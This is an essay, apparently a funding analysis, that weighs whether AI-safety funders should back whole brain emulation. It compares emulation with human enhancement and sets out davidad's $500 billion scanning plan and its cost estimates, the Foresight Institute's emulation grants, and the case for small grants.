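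DNA carries chemical marks that control which genes are active, and the main obstacle is that nobody fully knows how to give a laboratory-grown cell the marks a healthy embryo needs. Tsvibt acknowledges that this is the most politically contentious of the methods, that the child cannot consent, and that the child has to grow up first. If researchers solved the problem of the marks by 2031, the first children would turn 20 in about 2052, a few years after Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. Both hedges therefore depend on AGI arriving late. One argument in the LessWrong discussion *We have to Upgrade* is that people will probably get little from cognitive enhancement before AGI, and that advanced AGI could then develop emulation quickly.

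Cost is harder to compare because the $100,000 covers one selection procedure after the research has succeeded, while the tens of billions of dollars for a first emulation include the research. Tsvibt's summary table can't resolve the comparison, since tsvibt labels its figures "made-up numbers". One reader of *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* objected that emulation looked closer than the table suggested, citing a 48 percent chance by 2039 on the prediction market Manifold. The reply was that Manifold's traders have strong incentives to bet on questions that resolve soon, so its prices are weak evidence about distant events.

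Tsvibt works on human enhancement and so has a stake in the comparison, but has publicly asked whether greater human intelligence would raise or lower the risk from AGI. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Tsvibt (2025) expects it to lower the risk and invites counterarguments. One obvious counterargument is that some of the people with enhanced intelligence might build AGI sooner.

If a funder wants more capable human researchers in a world without AGI, enhancement looks like the better hedge, because each child would have an ordinary human brain and a failed project would give AI developers little they could use. But a funder who wants copies of a trusted adult, or a mind that researchers can pause and inspect, would still have to consider emulation, because enhancement cannot produce either.

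### Davidad's plan for emulation before 2040

Another response to the timing objection is that enough money could bring emulation forward. In 2023 davidad proposed a programme that he thought might produce human emulations before 2040, while he was working on a different plan at ARIA, a British research agency. He discussed the proposal with Anders Sandberg and with Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*. It would cost about $500 billion over 15 years. That is $33 billion a year, more than 20 times what the four large safety funders will together give to all AI safety work in 2026.

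The work described in the dialogue would go roughly as follows:

1. Grow organoids, small clumps of human neurons, thin enough for a microscope to record every cell while it fires.
2. Preserve, slice and expand the same tissue, then image its structure and the proteins in its membranes.
3. Train software to predict the recorded activity from the still images.
4. Mass-produce microscopes, scan a human brain, and use the software to turn the scan into equations that a computer can run.

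Davidad focused on membranes because of how fast people think. Within a person's reaction time, chemicals can diffuse across the tiny gap at a synapse but not much farther, so any other fast signalling must be electrical. Voltage differences in tissue exist only across membranes, and proteins in those membranes control the current. Davidad expected dozens of these proteins to behave differently enough to matter, so a map of the neurons' shapes would not be enough.

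He estimated the cost of the microscopes during the conversation. A human brain and spinal cord occupy about 1,400 cubic centimetres, and stretched elevenfold in each direction they would expand to 1.9 cubic metres. At the speed he assumed for light microscopes, imaging that much tissue in ten years would take about 600,000 machines. X-rays from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, penetrate much deeper than light and could work far faster.

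| | Light microscopes | Synchrotron X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Machines needed to finish in ten years | 600,000 | 300 beamlines |
| Price of each | $200,000 | $10 million |
| Total | $120 billion | $3 billion |
| Can distinguish many proteins | Perhaps | Barely |

The X-ray figure assumes that engineers can make the method ten times faster. It also assumes that researchers can infer the proteins from the size of each synapse and the shape of each neuron. They would first have to test this by labeling proteins in samples from every brain region, so even the cheap route still requires the difficult chemistry.

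The participants also discussed economies of scale. If the price of a microscope fell by 20 percent each time total production doubled, going from 600 microscopes to 600,000 would take about ten doublings and cut the price to about 11 percent of today's. The last of 600,000 would cost 1.4 percent as much as the first, but that figure overstates the saving because manufacturers have already built many such machines and today's price reflects that.

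Labelling the proteins was the obstacle davidad considered most likely to defeat the plan. He was about 70 percent confident that membrane proteins would be a blocker, and about 30 percent confident that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, would be. Another worry in the dialogue was that the team would never learn from its mistakes. If a simulated organoid behaved differently from the real one, the fault could lie in the simulation, the scan, the recording or some process nobody had thought to measure. The team could keep adjusting parameters until a bad model fitted the data.

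### What has happened since 2023

Imaging has improved a good deal. LICONN, the expansion method behind Binder's estimate of 900,000 microscope-years for a human brain, is six to seven times as fast as davidad assumed, although its developers demonstrated it on only a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. Laboratories can now stain up to 20 proteins in successive rounds, which is one of davidad's two suggested solutions to the labelling problem. Twenty is probably fewer than he wanted, and nobody has stained a whole brain this way.

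Other parts of the plan have advanced less. Davidad wanted to finish emulating the worm *C. elegans*, which still hasn't happened. The X-ray method still has an advocate, who wrote in the comments that elevenfold expansion should give a resolution of 27 nanometres, close to what researchers need to trace neurons. Nobody appears to have funded anything close to the whole programme.

Davidad himself has stopped pursuing emulation. When readers asked how an emulation could do research without changing its synapses, he replied that any process he knew of would probably produce emulations unable to learn or form memories. They might still be useful if hard problems can be divided into many short tasks (an idea known as factored cognition), but he was unsure about that. Even if emulations included every mechanism of learning, he wrote, "I still don't think this saves the world".

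One reader argued that language models could already do thinking that requires no new memories. A physicist's emulation might know far more string theory than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, but if it couldn't build on what it had worked out last week, it would never write an important new paper. AI has improved greatly since then, so the objection is stronger now. Another commenter guessed that even after a century of research, emulated people would choose a plausible solution to alignment that didn't work.

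The plan addresses the objection that a small field moves slowly, but not Binder's doubts about whether the result would be useful. A funder would be paying for faster development of a type of emulation whose designer thought it might not help.

### The Foresight Institute's grants

The Foresight Institute is the clearest exception among grantmakers concerned about AI risk. In August 2023 it opened a programme of $1 million to $1.2 million a year for neglected approaches to AI safety. One of its three subjects was brain-computer interfaces, emulation and "lo-fi" emulation, which means training a model on an animal's behaviour, sometimes with recordings of its brain, instead of copying its wiring. Foresight's example was a model trained on video of a mouse's whole life. Foresight also invited research into why the subject might not be worth pursuing.

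In an early appeal for more money, the Foresight Institute reported a recurring donation of about $1 million a year without naming the donor. Two known gifts to the institute don't account for it. Future of Life Institute's *Foresight Institute* (2023) records $290,000 for other Foresight programmes, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $175,000 in 2025 for general support.

Foresight's budget for AI grants has grown since then. Foresight Institute's *New funding category open in Foresight's AI safety grants* put it at $1.5 million to $2 million a year in late 2024, and its *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* put it at $4.5 million to $5.5 million in 2025. Emulation gets only part of this money, which also pays for computer security, research on groups of AI systems and the automation of research, as Foresight's *Fast Grants in Longevity Biotechnology & Molecular Nanotechnology* explains.

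The Foresight Institute has described at least seven grants for emulation or tools that would help it:

- Ed Boyden of MIT and Konrad Kording of the University of Pennsylvania received seed money to measure how every neuron in *C. elegans* responds to its inputs.
- Boyden and Uwe Kortshagen of the University of Minnesota are developing silicon nanoparticles to make living brain tissue more transparent, so that microscopes can see deeper.
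- One project combines expanded tissue with X-ray imaging, the basis of davidad's cheaper route.
- Another is a standard protocol for mapping a brain's connections with light microscopes.
- A modeller is simulating how a mature brain grows from a single cell.
- A lo-fi project is designing a test of whether a model trained on an animal's behaviour can pass for that animal.
- The last is the 2025 report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, which Foresight confirmed funding in Foresight Institute's *We are launching new AI Nodes in San Francisco & Berlin*.

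Foresight doesn't say how much each project received, but its grants typically ranged from $10,000 to just over $300,000. At $300,000 each, the seven projects would have cost about $2 million. The report may have had the most influence per dollar, since even Binder, who argues against funding emulation, relies heavily on it.

The Foresight Institute became more selective during 2025. On its neurotechnology page, it announced a change of focus, said it would fund only a few exceptional projects in the third-quarter round, and expressed a preference for practical methods such as lo-fi emulation over "costly long-term research". In November it changed the rules for all its grants, and it now favours projects that use AI as their main tool and applicants who will work at its new centres in San Francisco and Berlin. Around the same time, it sought donations for an emulation endowment. In October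 2026 Foresight's *Fund the science and technology of the future* still listed emulation among the subjects it supports, but did not list the endowment.

The latest call, Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, closed on 31 October 2026, with decisions expected about three months later. It covers direct work on emulation, cheaper connectomics, better ways to preserve brains, and evidence that lo-fi methods work. Grants typically range from $30,000 to $100,000. Foresight gives priority to projects that can show concrete results within one to three years, because it expects AGI soon.

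Foresight therefore largely accepts the objections about timing and cost and responds by choosing smaller, quicker projects, rather than making the hedging argument. But lo-fi methods weaken the reason for trusting an emulation. In the 2023 dialogue, Thiergart worried that a network trained to predict neural activity could match a person's responses while working differently inside, then behave unpredictably in new situations.

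Foresight also requires grantees to publish their code, data and results. This helps other researchers build on the work, but anyone who shares tsvibt's fears would want the opposite. Publishing a protocol for preserving tissue probably does little harm, but a discovery about how neurons learn would be available to AI companies as soon as it was published.

### The argument for small grants

A sceptic about a large programme can still favour modest spending. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, Binder scores a $10 million grant at 1.5 basis points per billion dollars, 30 times the score of a $1 billion grant, and thinks the smaller grant might be worth making. The argument for it rests on his assumptions about AGI, cost and the need for a moratorium, plus only the assumption that the first few million dollars achieve much more per dollar than the rest.

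A small grant also looks better when the funder allows for spillover into AI progress. On Binder's figures, $10 million would provide half the benefit of $100 million but speed up AI by only about two hours, a tenth as much. Getting AGI a year earlier would have to raise existential risk by about 0.7 percentage points to cancel the smaller grant's benefit, compared with 0.14 points for the larger grant. Some safety researchers would put the increase above 0.7 points, and on their estimates even $10 million would do net harm unless the funder chose projects carefully.

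The Foresight Institute's early grantmaking gives some idea of how much money the field could use. Its first ten grants totaled $440,000. It also found 12 applications that deserved support but that it couldn't afford, and the projects it did fund could have used more. Meeting all of those requests would have taken another $3 million to $5 million across its three subjects, so a donor with $100 million for emulation would have had to create most of the projects.

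Which work to fund depends on what AI would otherwise redo. In the 2023 dialogue, the participants ranked parts of the programme by how soon AI could speed them up. They put image analysis first, where AI was already helping, followed by modelling the nervous system. They expected designing microscopes to be harder to automate, and managing their manufacture and repair harder still. By that ranking, a donor should leave tracing software to AI companies and fund physical work whose results will last, such as recordings from living animals or tests of new stains.

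The best small project may be an experiment that could rule out a large one. Davidad's light-microscope and X-ray routes differ in price by a factor of 40, and the choice between them depends largely on whether researchers can infer a synapse's proteins from its shape. They could test this on small tissue samples. If shape proved a poor guide, funders would know not to build X-ray beamlines for this purpose.

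Even so, small emulation grants have to compete with other small grants. A score of 1.5 is far below NunoSempere's median of 37 for technical safety research. Binder's figure would have to be about 25 times too low for an average $10 million emulation grant to match that median, though an unusually good project might match it anyway. A large funder would also have to spend staff time learning an unfamiliar field to place about 1 percent of its annual safety budget. It could avoid most of that work by giving the money to Foresight, which already has technical advisers and more good applicants than it can fund.

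### Benefits after the transition to AGI

Binder left the longer-term future out of his calculation. He mentions that emulations might take part in a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would think carefully about its values before making irreversible choices, and that they might provide a standard for checking what people value. He also thinks emulations could be desirable in the long run as improved embodiments of human values. Foresight lists a broader range of benefits, including medicine, longer lives in digital form, space exploration and insight into consciousness. Schons emphasises science, since researchers could manipulate an emulation like any computer model while keeping the realism of an actual nervous system.

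These benefits could be enormous, but most of them don't depend on funding emulation now. If people survive the arrival of AGI and keep control of it, AI could help them build emulations within a few years. A long reflection lasting centuries would lose almost nothing if emulations joined it a little later. The benefits will never arrive if people don't survive. A funder who wants emulations to exist in 2200 may therefore do best to spend its money on AGI safety.

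Preserving brains is an exception, because a brain that decays cannot be scanned later. Better chemical preservation would give people who die before emulation works some chance of being emulated afterwards, without helping AI developers understand how neurons learn. It would hardly shorten the wait for the first emulation, since finding a brain to scan isn't the slow part. A laboratory might also discover later that its chemicals had destroyed something important. The value of preservation lies mainly in the lives it might save, so a funder that counts only reductions in existential risk would see almost no value in it, but one with wider goals could reasonably pay for it.

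The memo omits possible harms as well as benefits. If emulations can suffer, someone with enough computers could copy a person thousands of times and mistreat every copy, and a rushed project could accidentally create damaged minds. Funders who care about the long-term future would have to weigh these harms, which makes research on protecting emulations easier to justify than research on building them sooner.
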